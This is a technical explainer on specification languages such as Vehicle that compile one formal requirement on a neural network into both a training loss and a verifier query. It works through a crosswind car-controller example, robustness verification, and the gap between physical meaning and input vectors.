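# Specification languages that compile one requirement into both a training loss and a verifier query

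## Training a neural network and checking it against a requirement

A neural network is a function that computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training program chooses. This makes networks useful where nobody knows how to write the function by hand, but hard to use in an aircraft or a car, where somebody has to vouch for what the function does. In these applications, engineers start from a *requirement*, a statement in engineering terms of what the network must or must not do. They can push the network towards the requirement during training, then run another program that tries to prove that the finished network meets it.

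Training a neural network and checking it against a requirement are usually separate jobs, with separate tools and separate versions of the requirement. Researchers have built specification languages that let an engineer write the requirement once, formally, and then compile it into both a training objective and a query for the verifier. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present the main example in *Vehicle*, which illustrates the language with a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The requirement is that whenever both readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre line (half the road's width plus the largest sensor error), the output $f(x)$ satisfies $|f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$.

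### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The network is a function $f_\theta : \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$. It takes a list of $m$ numbers and returns a list of $n$ numbers, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the *weights*. The calculation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The car's controller has three layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks ranging from about a hundred weights, in an artificial puzzle, to 138 million, in an image classifier.

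To train a network, an engineer needs examples, each an input $x$ paired with the wanted output $y$. A *prediction loss* $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's answer lies from $y$. For a quantity such as a velocity this is typically the squared error. For a choice among classes it is typically cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right class. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

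$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the examples. The standard method is *gradient descent*. The program starts from more or less random weights and works out, for every weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

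The requirement appears nowhere in this formula. If the network ends up meeting it, that is because the examples happened to lead there.

### What the data leave open

The best-studied requirement shows why examples are not enough. *Local robustness* means that a small change to a known input should cause only a small change in the output. For a known input $\hat{x}$, say one photograph, the formula is

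$$\forall x.\; \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta$$

The double bars denote distance, $\epsilon$ is how far the input may move, and $\delta$ is how far the output may move in response. The most common measure of distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the set of permitted inputs a box around $\hat{x}$.

The difficulty comes from the "for all". The box contains infinitely many inputs (or, on a real computer, an enormous number), and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula ranges over inputs that belong to no data set. Likewise, an engineer may have recorded thousands of pairs of sensor readings from the car, but the requirement covers every pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25.

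In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tried to make networks more robust by training them on extra examples, made by adding random noise to images of clothes and traffic signs. Under attack, these networks did worse than networks trained without the extra examples. Their explanation is that random sampling in a space with hundreds of dimensions hardly ever lands on the inputs that cause trouble, so one has to search for them.

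### Searching for bad inputs

The usual way of looking is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It reuses the machinery of training but turns it round: the weights stay fixed and the input moves. The program picks a starting point in the permitted region, works out which small change to each input coordinate would make the loss worse, and takes a step that way. If the step leads out of the region, the program moves the point back to the nearest permitted one, which is the "projection". Then it repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

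$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient with respect to the input, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its signs, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. (Since the input climbs towards a higher loss, "descent" is an odd name for it. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

Testing a network on random inputs can make it look much more robust than searching for violations does. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) used the data alone to train a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. They then tested local robustness with $\epsilon = 0.3$, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, and $\delta = 0.05$. The network met the condition on 85.64% of inputs chosen at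 random from the boxes, but on only 0.49% of inputs chosen by PGD. These settings are harsh, since 0.3 is a large change to a pixel and 0.05 is a small change to an output, so the 0.49% is not a general measure of how robust digit classifiers are.

The same experimenters also trained a controller for a small gliding drone, with six inputs instead of hundreds, and some of its failures were easy to find. The controller's typical error was about 3% of its output range. One requirement was that the drone should always pitch up when it is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The network trained on data alone met this requirement in none of the random samples. The data may have held few such situations, or the behaviour in the data may have differed from what the engineers wanted, but the average error is not enough to tell which.

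PGD is a good way to search for counterexamples, but finding none does not prove that the network meets the requirement. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, which is a decent reason to trust it in practice. They also grant that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could exist where methods of this kind do not find them.

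The search can also serve training. At each step the program first looks for a bad input near each example and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that bad input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

This is adversarial training, and in this form it covers only robustness around examples. To train for a requirement like the car's, an engineer needs to replace the quantity inside the maximum with a *logical loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates that requirement. Training then minimises the logical loss together with the ordinary prediction loss.

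### What a verifier does

A *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the region or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the condition. Most verifiers require the region and the condition to be linear, meaning they consist of inequalities between weighted sums.

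Verifiers work by looking for a violation. The engineer, or a compiler, hands over a *query*: a set of constraints whose solution would be a counterexample. If the constraints have no solution, the requirement holds. Take a toy network with one input and one ReLU unit, $y = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, and the requirement that $y \le 0.9$ whenever $0 \le x \le 1$. The query asks for an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $y > 0.9$. The ReLU makes the problem non-linear, so the verifier splits it into two cases:

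- If $2x - 1 \le 0$, then $y = 0$, and no solution exists.
- If $2x - 1 \ge 0$, then $y = 2x - 1$, and any $x$ above 0.95 is a solution.

So $x = 1$ is a counterexample. If the requirement had been $y \le 1$, neither case would have had a solution, which would have proved that the requirement holds.

One unit gives two cases, twenty give up to about a million, and realistic networks have thousands of units. Verifiers avoid most of the splitting by first calculating the range of each unit's input, since a unit whose input never changes sign needs no split. Still, the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof has to cover every case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number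 of splits in a proof, and therefore its size, can grow exponentially with the number of units.

In practice, a verifier may also run out of time or give up before finding a proof or a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, received nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

Three names recur in this work:

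- Marabou, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, is the verifier that Vehicle uses; it combines case splitting with linear programming.
- ONNX is the common file format for trained networks.
- VNN-LIB is the common format for queries. A VNN-LIB file holds only the constraints, and the network stays in its own ONNX file, so that, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the verifier can work on the same file that engineers deploy.

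Training on data alone rarely produces a network that a verifier can prove robust. Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou on accurate networks with no special training and could prove robustness for between 0 and 1.5% of the images, depending on the data set and the definition of robustness. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, required only that the right digit keep the highest score when pixels change by up to 0.2, which is a milder condition than a bound on the change in output. Their network trained only on data was 97.6% accurate, but Marabou found a counterexample for every image it checked.

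### One requirement, written three times

An engineer therefore has to write the requirement in the training code and in the verifier's query, and often in a proof about the whole system as well. In the car example, the goal is to keep the car on the road, and proving that it stays there involves reasoning about wind, sensors and motion as well as the controller. One way to do this is with an *interactive theorem prover*, software such as Agda or Rocq in which a person builds a proof that the machine checks. The proof about the car assumes that the controller meets its requirement, so the engineer has to write the requirement there too.

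Each tool has its own language. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, the default practice is to write the specification three times and judge informally that the versions are equivalent. This is hard to judge because the versions differ in form and units. For the car, the training code would contain arithmetic that returns a larger number for a worse violation. The query would contain the negation of the requirement, because a query describes a counterexample, and its numbers would refer to rescaled sensor readings instead of metres. The theorem prover would hold a logical statement about the controller, in metres.

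Long verifier queries make errors harder to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of local robustness for an image classifier with ten classes, which takes one line as a formula but a couple of thousand lines in the original version of VNN-LIB. Few people will read that closely enough to notice a wrong sign, and mismatches between what people trained for and what they verified have turned up even for robustness. The step from verifying the network to verifying the whole system has been just as informal. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, know of only one earlier attempt to combine a verifier's result with a separate proof about the surrounding system in this way, and its developers joined the two by hand, on paper.

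Compiling the loss and the query from a single text removes the need to compare versions by eye, but it requires trusting the compiler. Its usefulness depends on whether the loss and the query mean the same thing, and whether their common origin helps anyone trace the weights back to the requirement. It is not obvious that they mean the same thing, because a loss measures how good or bad a result is by degree, while a query either has a solution or has none.

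*Traceability* is the ability to follow recorded, checkable connections from a requirement to whatever people built or tested to meet it, and back again. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, but in a neural network they have to trace it to the weights, and no single weight carries out a requirement by itself. Using one specification for both training and verification could make the connection easier to record, but a mistake in it could affect both. If the engineer types 2.25 where the car needs 3.25, training and verification will both use the smaller region, and the network can pass verification without meeting the intended requirement.

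## Writing a requirement once in a specification language

An engineer usually starts with a requirement on the whole machine, such as that a car must stay on the road. Somebody then has to work out what the network must do for the machine to meet that requirement, and can write the result in a specification language. Daggitt and colleagues use a car example simple enough to work through with pencil and paper. They adapted it from a problem that Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore published in 1990, replacing the ordinary program that steered the car with a small neural network.

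### From the road to the network

The requirement on the whole system is that the car never leaves the road if the speed of the crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The requirement does not limit the wind speed itself, so the wind may build up to a gale if it does so gradually.

The model follows the car's sideways motion in steps. Let $p_t$ be the car's distance from the centre line at step $t$ (negative on one side), $v_t$ its sideways velocity and $w_t$ the wind speed. In each step, the velocity and the wind together move the car:

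$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}$$

The sensor then takes the reading $x_0$ of the new position, and the car adds the network's output $f(x)$ to its velocity.

A little algebra shows where the numbers in the network's requirement come from. In the step just finished, the car moved by $p_{t+1} - p_t$. In the next step it will move by the same amount again, plus the network's correction $f(x)$, plus whatever shift $d$ occurs in the wind:

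$$p_{t+2} = 2p_{t+1} - p_t + f(x) + d$$

The network has no access to the positions, only to readings with errors $e_0$ and $e_1$, so that $x_0 = p_{t+1} + e_0$ and $x_1 = p_t + e_1$. Substituting these gives

$$p_{t+2} = \big(f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1\big) - 2e_0 + e_1 + d$$

The two sensor errors can contribute at most 0.75 metres and the wind at most 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the bracket. That is the limit in the network's requirement, which in full is

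$$|x_0| \le 3.25 \;\wedge\; |x_1| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

If the car was on the road at the last two steps, both readings satisfy the condition on the left, so the car will also be on the road at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this by induction in the theorem prover Agda. They call the statement about the car as a whole the *system property*, and the statement about the controller, in metres, the *solution property*.

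The solution property accounts for the wind and the width of the road only through the numbers 3.25 and 1.25, so somebody would have to redo the algebra if the road became narrower. The controller also does not really need a neural network, because the formula $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_0$ makes the bracketed expression exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the example is a toy and that a real controller would have other goals, such as reaching waypoints and avoiding obstacles.

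### The specification, line by line

Here is the solution property in Vehicle. I adapted the listing published by Daggitt and colleagues, using shorter names and the current manual's syntax.

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
now    = 0
before = 1

type Change = Tensor Real [1]

@network
controller : Readings -> Change

normalise : Readings -> Readings
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

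onRoad : Readings -> Bool
onRoad x = -3.25 <= x ! now <= 3.25 and
           -3.25 <= x ! before <= 3.25

steersBack : Readings -> Bool
steersBack x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < y + 2 * (x ! now) - (x ! before) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . onRoad x => steersBack x
```

The file begins with types. A *tensor* is an array of numbers with fixed dimensions, so `Tensor Real [2]` is a list of exactly two real numbers. The next two lines name the list's positions, which Vehicle counts from zero. The exclamation mark looks up an entry, so `x ! now` is the current reading.

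The line under `@network` declares only the controller's type, with two numbers as input and one as output. According to the *Networks* page of Vehicle's manual, the file deliberately omits weights and layers so that engineers can train and verify a range of candidate networks against the same specification. Each network must have a single input tensor and a single output tensor, but a specification may declare several networks.

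The function `normalise` rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, which this network uses for its inputs. The keyword `foreach` builds the new tensor entry by entry.

The two functions that follow return true or false. `onRoad` is the left-hand side of the requirement, and `steersBack` is the right-hand side. `steersBack` rescales the readings, runs the network on them, and names the single output number `y`. The inequality on its last line uses `x`, the readings in metres, rather than the rescaled ones.

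The `@property` annotation marks a declaration that the network must satisfy. The quantifier `forall x` ranges over every pair of real numbers, and the arrow `=>` ("implies") restricts the claim to the pairs that matter. Without this restriction, which is easy to forget, the claim would also cover a car a kilometre from the road, and the verifier could return a counterexample that no sensor will ever produce. The Vehicle manual warns of such spurious counterexamples when a specification does not confine the inputs to their normal range. Vehicle also has a quantifier `exists`, for requiring that at least one input have a given effect.

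Because a tensor's type includes its dimensions, the compiler can check sizes before anyone trains or verifies a network. If the engineer wrote `x ! 2`, the compiler would report an error because `x` has no third reading. Vehicle's *Tensors* gives another example that the type-checker rejects, a matrix declared as 2-by-2 whose rows each contain three numbers. These checks are a small convenience with two inputs, but they are more useful with a 784-pixel image or a specification of several hundred lines, where such mistakes are harder to see.

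However, the types do not specify what the numbers mean. If the engineer swapped `now` and `before`, the compiler would still accept the specification, because both would be valid positions in the tensor. It would also accept `controller x` in place of `controller (normalise x)`, because `normalise` takes `Readings` and returns `Readings`. The specification would then describe a network that works directly in metres.

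### What the engineer supplies later

The car's specification leaves only the network open. Other specifications leave more open, and Vehicle has two further declarations for this purpose. A specification of local robustness for handwritten digits might begin like this:

```
@network
classify : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
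images : Tensor Real [n, 28, 28]
```

A *parameter* is a constant whose value the engineer chooses when running the compiler. Making `epsilon` a parameter lets the engineer use the same file for large and small changes to an image. Vehicle's *Parameters* lists truth values, real numbers, and several kinds of whole number as the permitted types. With the option `infer=True`, the compiler works out the value itself, as it does for `n` by counting the images in the data set. If a second data set holds the labels and is also declared with size `n`, compilation fails when the two sizes differ.

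A *data set* is a table of numbers too large to type into the specification, so the engineer supplies it as an IDX file. If a property uses `forall x in images`, Vehicle reports one answer for the whole collection, which is "false" if the property fails for even one image. With `foreach x in images`, Vehicle reports an answer for each image. Networks without special training fail around most images, so the single answer would usually be of little use.

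To verify the car's controller, an engineer types something like this:

```
vehicle verify --specification car.vcl \
  --network controller:controller.onnx --verifier Marabou
```

This command connects the name `controller` to a file of trained weights. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* documents similar options for parameters and data sets.

Training works differently because the weights are still changing. Vehicle's *Training with a specification* explains that the compiler turns each property into a Python function, which takes the current model from the engineer and returns a logical loss. The engineer also makes several choices that the specification does not contain. They pick a *differentiable logic*, the rule for turning "and", "or" and comparisons into arithmetic. They can replace the method of searching for bad inputs, and they set a weight that balances the logical loss against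 the prediction loss. The manual's example weights the two losses equally.

The specification fixes the formulas, the tensor sizes and numbers such as 3.25, while the network, the data and the parameters come from outside it. The parameters need particular care because the engineer passes them separately to the training script and the verifier. If the engineer trains with `epsilon` at 0.1 but verifies with 0.01, the verifier checks a weaker requirement than the one used in training, even though both use the same specification file.

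### From DL2 to Vehicle

The idea of using one constraint language for two jobs predates Vehicle. In 2019, Marc Fischer and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *DL2: Training and Querying Neural Networks with Logic*. DL2 translates a logical constraint into a loss that is zero when the constraint holds and positive when it does not. An engineer can lower this loss by changing the weights, which trains the network, or by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input, which searches for an input with some wanted combination of features. Fischer and colleagues call this search "querying", but it differs from a verifier query because it uses numerical optimisation and, like PGD, cannot prove that no solution exists.

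Daggitt and colleagues presented Vehicle at a workshop in 2022. They argued that verification is only one step in producing a verified network, because the specification should influence training beforehand and people may want to use it afterwards in a proof about a larger system. The software took longer to cover all of this. The manual for version 0.1.0, whose pages date from March 2023, already had chapters on verification and on export to a theorem prover, but its chapter *Training with a specification (TODO)* contains only a note that the work is under way.

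By 2025 the compiler could produce all three outputs. Daggitt and colleagues describe losses for TensorFlow (a software library for training networks), queries for Marabou and code for Agda. Their August 2026 paper at ICFP, a conference on functional programming, describes training through PyTorch, another such library, and adds export to three more theorem provers: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

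In that paper, Daggitt and colleagues also defend giving Vehicle its own language instead of building it into a theorem prover, as many formal verification projects do. In a talk the same year, Daggitt (2026) called the theorem-prover approach the obvious one. It would let people state the requirement and reason about the network inside one trusted system. Daggitt and colleagues object to it mostly on practical grounds. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in a theorem prover supported three of them and still struggled with the size of the networks. They know of no theorem prover that can connect to the libraries people use for training. They also doubt that machine-learning engineers would adopt a tool that required working in a theorem prover. That last point is a guess, but the lack of a connection to training libraries is a serious obstacle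 for anyone who wants a loss and a proof from the same text.

Vehicle is still changing quickly. Its documentation index lists 35 versions up to 0.25.1, from June 2026, and the manual is now at 0.26.1. The language has changed too. The 2025 listing of the car's specification uses the type `Rat`, for rational numbers, where the 2026 version uses `Real`. An old specification file may therefore need editing before a new compiler accepts it.

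According to the current manual, the outputs are as follows:

- **Training:** losses for PyTorch and TensorFlow, using either DL2 or Vehicle's own differentiable logic. The manual contradicts itself about which of these is the default, so an engineer should set the logic explicitly.
- **Verification:** queries in Marabou's own format or in VNN-LIB. Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle can run itself.
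- **Theorem provers:** Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, according to the table of supported operations. The page on exporting names only Agda and Rocq.

The outputs do not all support the same parts of the language. Powers, logarithms and exponentials work in a loss, but the compiler cannot yet translate them into a query. Verification also needs linear constraints, so it cannot handle a requirement that multiplies a quantified variable by itself. Vehicle only partially supports `foreach` in training, although the car's specification uses it. A valid specification can therefore compile into one output and not the other, so writing a requirement once is enough only when both outputs support it.

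### Which tools derive both a loss and a query

Several other tools accept a formal requirement on a network, but most of them serve either training or verification.

DNNV and CAISAR support verification but don't produce a training loss. Daggitt and colleagues compare Vehicle with both and note that the two tools' main purpose is to let engineers use different verifiers without rewriting the property for each one. Both tools offer a wider choice of verifiers than Vehicle, whose users have to run any verifier other than Marabou separately.

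CAISAR can also handle requirements that involve several networks, such as a comparison between an old network and its replacement. Its language allowed such specifications from early on, but its developers explained when they released version 2.0 that the tool had been unable to translate them into queries. They added a method, which Girard-Satabin (2024) summarises in *Update changelog*, that generates a new ONNX file containing the networks and parts of the specification. This works only for certain patterns of specification. The verifier also examines the generated file rather than the one that engineers deploy, so the result depends on CAISAR having built that file correctly.

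The software property-driven-ml, which accompanies the experiments by Flinkow and colleagues on digits and the gliding drone, covers the training side. Its entry in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is titled *Property-Driven Machine Learning* and shows that the engineer states a requirement by combining ready-made Python objects instead of using a separate specification language. For instance, the engineer can combine a box of radius 0.1 around each image as the input region with a limit of 0.05 on the change in output. Other objects cover group fairness and bounds on the output. The engineer then picks a differentiable logic from a list that is longer than Vehicle's and includes DL2 and several fuzzy logics (logics in which a statement can be partly true).

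The library uses these components to calculate a logical loss and to check whether the condition holds at the inputs that a gradient-based attack finds. The *attack-tested satisfaction* is the share of cases in which the attack finds no violation. The library does not write verifier queries, so an engineer who wants to check the trained network with Marabou has to write the requirement a second time.

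| Tool | What the engineer writes | Training loss | Query for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | A constraint in DL2's language | Yes | No, only a numerical search |
| DNNV | A property of a trained network | No | Yes, for several verifiers |
| CAISAR | A specification of one or more trained networks | No | Yes, for several verifiers |
| property-driven-ml | Python objects for the input region and the output condition | Yes | No, only a gradient-based attack |
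| Vehicle | A specification of one or more networks | Yes | Yes, for Marabou or as VNN-LIB files |

Of these five, only Vehicle derives both a training loss and a formal query from the same text. DL2 and property-driven-ml use a single statement of the requirement for both training and testing, so they avoid some of the copying. But both tools use the loss to guide their search for violations, so where the loss represents the requirement poorly, the search may go wrong in the same places as the training. A verifier works from the constraints themselves and does not use the loss.

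## The embedding gap between physical meaning and input vectors

The car's requirement limits sensor readings in metres, but the network and the verifier's query use rescaled readings. Translating a requirement into conditions on the network's inputs is easy for a car on a straight road but takes a lot of computation for a controller with many switches. Nobody knows how to do it exactly when the inputs are sentences.

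### Encoding, network, decoding

People can interpret a distance, an image or a sentence. Daggitt and colleagues call the set of such objects the *problem space*, $\mathcal{P}$, and the set of possible answers the *result space*, $\mathcal{R}$. A network works only on lists of numbers, and it learns best when the inputs have similar scales. Engineers therefore put a function on each side of it:

- The *embedding function* $e : \mathcal{P} \to \mathbb{R}^m$ encodes an object as the $m$ numbers that the network receives. The *input space* is the set of all such lists, including those that no real object produces.
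- The *unembedding function* $u : \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathcal{R}$ decodes the network's $n$ outputs into an answer.

The composite $u \circ f \circ e$, read from right to left, encodes an object, runs the network $f$ and decodes the result.

For the car, $e$ is the function `normalise` in the specification, which turns 3.25 metres into 0.90625. The function $u$ changes nothing, because the network already returns a change in velocity. For a handwritten digit classifier, $e$ typically divides each pixel's brightness by the maximum brightness, and $u$ picks the digit with the highest score.

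### A proof in three steps

The network is one part of a larger system, which Daggitt and colleagues write as $s(\cdot)$, a program with a hole in it. Filling the hole with the composite gives $s(u \circ f \circ e)$. The aim is to prove the system property $\Psi$, for example that the car never leaves the road. They split the proof into three statements, using the solution property $\Phi$, about the composite, and a *network property* $\Xi$, about the bare network:

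1. $\Xi(f)$. The trained network has the network property.
2. $\forall g.\; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$. Any network with the network property has the solution property once the encoding and decoding are in place.
3. $\forall h.\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$. Any component with the solution property makes the whole system safe.

The slides by Cordeiro and colleagues condense this into a single chain from $\Xi$ through $\Phi$ to $\Psi$. In the longer version, the second and third statements hold for every network $g$ and every component $h$, so an engineer who retrains the network only has to prove the first statement again.

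For the car, $\Phi$ is the property in metres from the previous section. Writing each reading as $x = 8z - 4$, where $z$ is the rescaled value, turns it into $\Xi$:

$$0.09375 \le z_0, z_1 \le 0.90625 \;\Rightarrow\; 2.75 < f(z) + 16z_0 - 8z_1 < 5.25$$

The two properties are equivalent because the rescaling of readings is one-to-one. Still, a road engineer could check $\Phi$ against the width of the road but would struggle to tell that $\Xi$ is about a road.

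### Why the middle step suits neither kind of tool

Verifiers are good at the first step. Daggitt and colleagues write that verifiers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred. Theorem provers are good at the third step, which requires reasoning about ordinary software and physics, often by induction over time.

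The second step needs features of both a verifier and a theorem prover. A verifier cannot reason about words, switch positions or whatever calculation $e$ performs. A theorem prover can express all of these, but its user would have to write $\Xi$ by hand and then reason about it. For the car, $\Xi$ fits on one line, but for a 784-pixel image even a simple box needs 1,568 bounds, and Daggitt and colleagues have in mind networks with tens of thousands of inputs. Writing $\Xi$ by hand would also bring back the copying between tools that a single specification should remove.

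Their solution is to have a compiler derive $\Xi$. The engineer writes $\Phi$, $e$ and $u$ in the specification, and the compiler eliminates the problem-space quantities by algebra. The car's conditions stay in metres, so somebody who knows about roads and nothing about machine learning can still review them. (The reviewer also has to check `normalise` itself, because the compiler will translate a wrong encoding just as readily.)

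Cordeiro and colleagues consider a single, more expressive language for training, specification and proof, in which every change of representation would have to be an explicit type conversion. They conclude that in one sense the gap would disappear, but the difficulty of carrying a proof from one space to the other would move into the conversion functions.

In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues use a shorter, two-part decomposition: the network satisfies its specification, and any function that satisfies the specification makes the system safe. They now describe the difficulty as a gap between symbolic components and "sub-symbolic" ones, whose internal numbers have no readable meaning. The encoding no longer has its own step, which suits a reader who trusts the compiler, but the three-step version shows more clearly where an encoding can go wrong.

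### Two meanings of "embedding gap"

Daggitt and colleagues use *embedding gap* to mean the lack of a practical method for the middle step. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term differently, although Daggitt and Komendantskaya worked on both papers. It covers networks that classify sentences, and uses the term for mismatches between a geometric region of vectors and the meanings that the region should cover. One mismatch is that every sentence has a vector but most vectors belong to no sentence, so $e$ has no inverse on most of the input space. Another is that $e$ can place two sentences with different meanings close together.

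The first problem comes from missing tools, and a good compiler can solve it for some encodings. The second is beyond a compiler, which needs a $\Phi$ to start from, because nobody can write down a formula for "every question that asks whether the speaker is a robot". The researcher has to choose a region of vectors directly and hope that it matches that set of questions.

### Regions that are too large or too small

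The requirement concerns a set of real objects, which $e$ maps to a set of vectors. Ideally the verifier would check exactly those vectors, but in practice it checks a simple region, usually a box. If the box contains all of those vectors and some extra ones, a proof still holds for every real object in the set, but a counterexample may be spurious. If the box leaves out some of those vectors, a proof does not cover the corresponding objects.

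Cordeiro and colleagues give a small example of a box that is too large. An input has two possible values, "Yes" and "No", which the engineer encodes as 0 and 1. The query could state that $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, but each "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Engineers usually let $x$ take any value from 0 to 1 instead, so the box includes values such as 0.5 that represent neither "Yes" nor "No".

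A toy network shows what can happen. Let

$$y = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 4x - 2)$$

and require that $y \le 0.5$. The output is 0 for one answer and 0 for the other, so the network meets the requirement for every input it will ever receive. Over the whole interval, however, the verifier finds $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, and reports a violation. The engineer may then spend time retraining a network that had nothing wrong with it.

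With one Yes/No input, the engineer can replace the query over the whole interval with two queries, each fixing the input at one of its two values. This soon becomes impractical, since ten independent Yes/No inputs have 1,024 combinations and twenty have about a million. The engineer can still accept a proof over the whole interval, because the interval includes both values, but that proof can fail because of values in between that never occur.

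Most vectors in a box around a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence, yet the box may leave out nearly all of that sentence's paraphrases.

### Measuring the gap for sentences

Casadio and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions. The first has 6,800 sentences. In half of them, a user asks, or may be asking, whether they are talking to a robot, which recent laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. The second has 2,917 questions, about half of them medical. They used Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, as $e$. The network they tested was a small classifier with 30 inputs that had to recognise the robot questions in the first collection or the medical questions in the second.

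They used three measures:

- *Verified satisfaction*, which they call verifiability, is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right class throughout.
- *Generalisability* is the share of new sentences with the right meaning whose vectors fall inside the regions.
- *Embedding error* is the share of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence from the wrong class.

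They generated variants of the original sentences by adding typing errors, dropping or reordering words and, for the medical questions, having a language model rephrase them. They first tried a cube around each original vector, and a single large box around the whole class, which they shrank to exclude known sentences of the other class. Then they tried boxes based on meaning, encoding several variants of each sentence and drawing a box around the resulting vectors, after rotating the data so that the box fitted more tightly. The table gives the results from the verifier ERAN for a classifier without special training.

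| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes ($\epsilon = 0.005$) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

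The tiny cubes around medical questions are the clearest case of a guarantee that covers very little. The verifier proved nearly all of them, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences, so the verification rate would be misleading if reported alone. For the large box around the whole class, the verification rate stayed at 0% even after the researchers trained networks specifically on regions that large.

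At least for the medical questions, the boxes around variants did better. They contained about as many new sentences as the larger cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many boxes as cubes, even though the boxes' average volume was about 200 times greater. So a region's shape matters as well as its size. The difference was smaller with Marabou, which is more precise on these networks and verified 61.57% of the boxes and 37.96% of the cubes.

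The generalisability figures in the table overstate the protection the boxes give, for two reasons. The researchers tested the boxes on variants of the same sentences, made by the same kinds of change used to build the boxes. They also counted sentences in every box, including boxes the verifier had not proved. The 47.67% for robot questions is therefore weak evidence of protection, since ERAN proved fewer than one in fifty of those boxes.

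### What training on the regions gained

Casadio and colleagues then trained classifiers adversarially, confining the PGD search to the boxes around variants. Verified satisfaction, measured with Marabou, rose from 61.57% to 82.24% on the medical boxes and from 11.69% to 45.12% on the robot boxes. Adding the variants to the training data instead lowered the medical figure to 38.22% and barely changed the robot figure.

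They credit the improvement to choosing regions by meaning, but their numbers only partly support this. Adversarial training on plain cubes, chosen without regard to meaning, reached 66.22% on the same medical boxes and 41.93% on the robot boxes. The choice of region mattered a good deal for the medical questions, but most of the gain on the robot questions came from adversarial training itself. Results also depended on the verifier. For one medical classifier and one set of boxes, the proved share ranged from 29.10% with CORA to 88.41% with α,β-CROWN.

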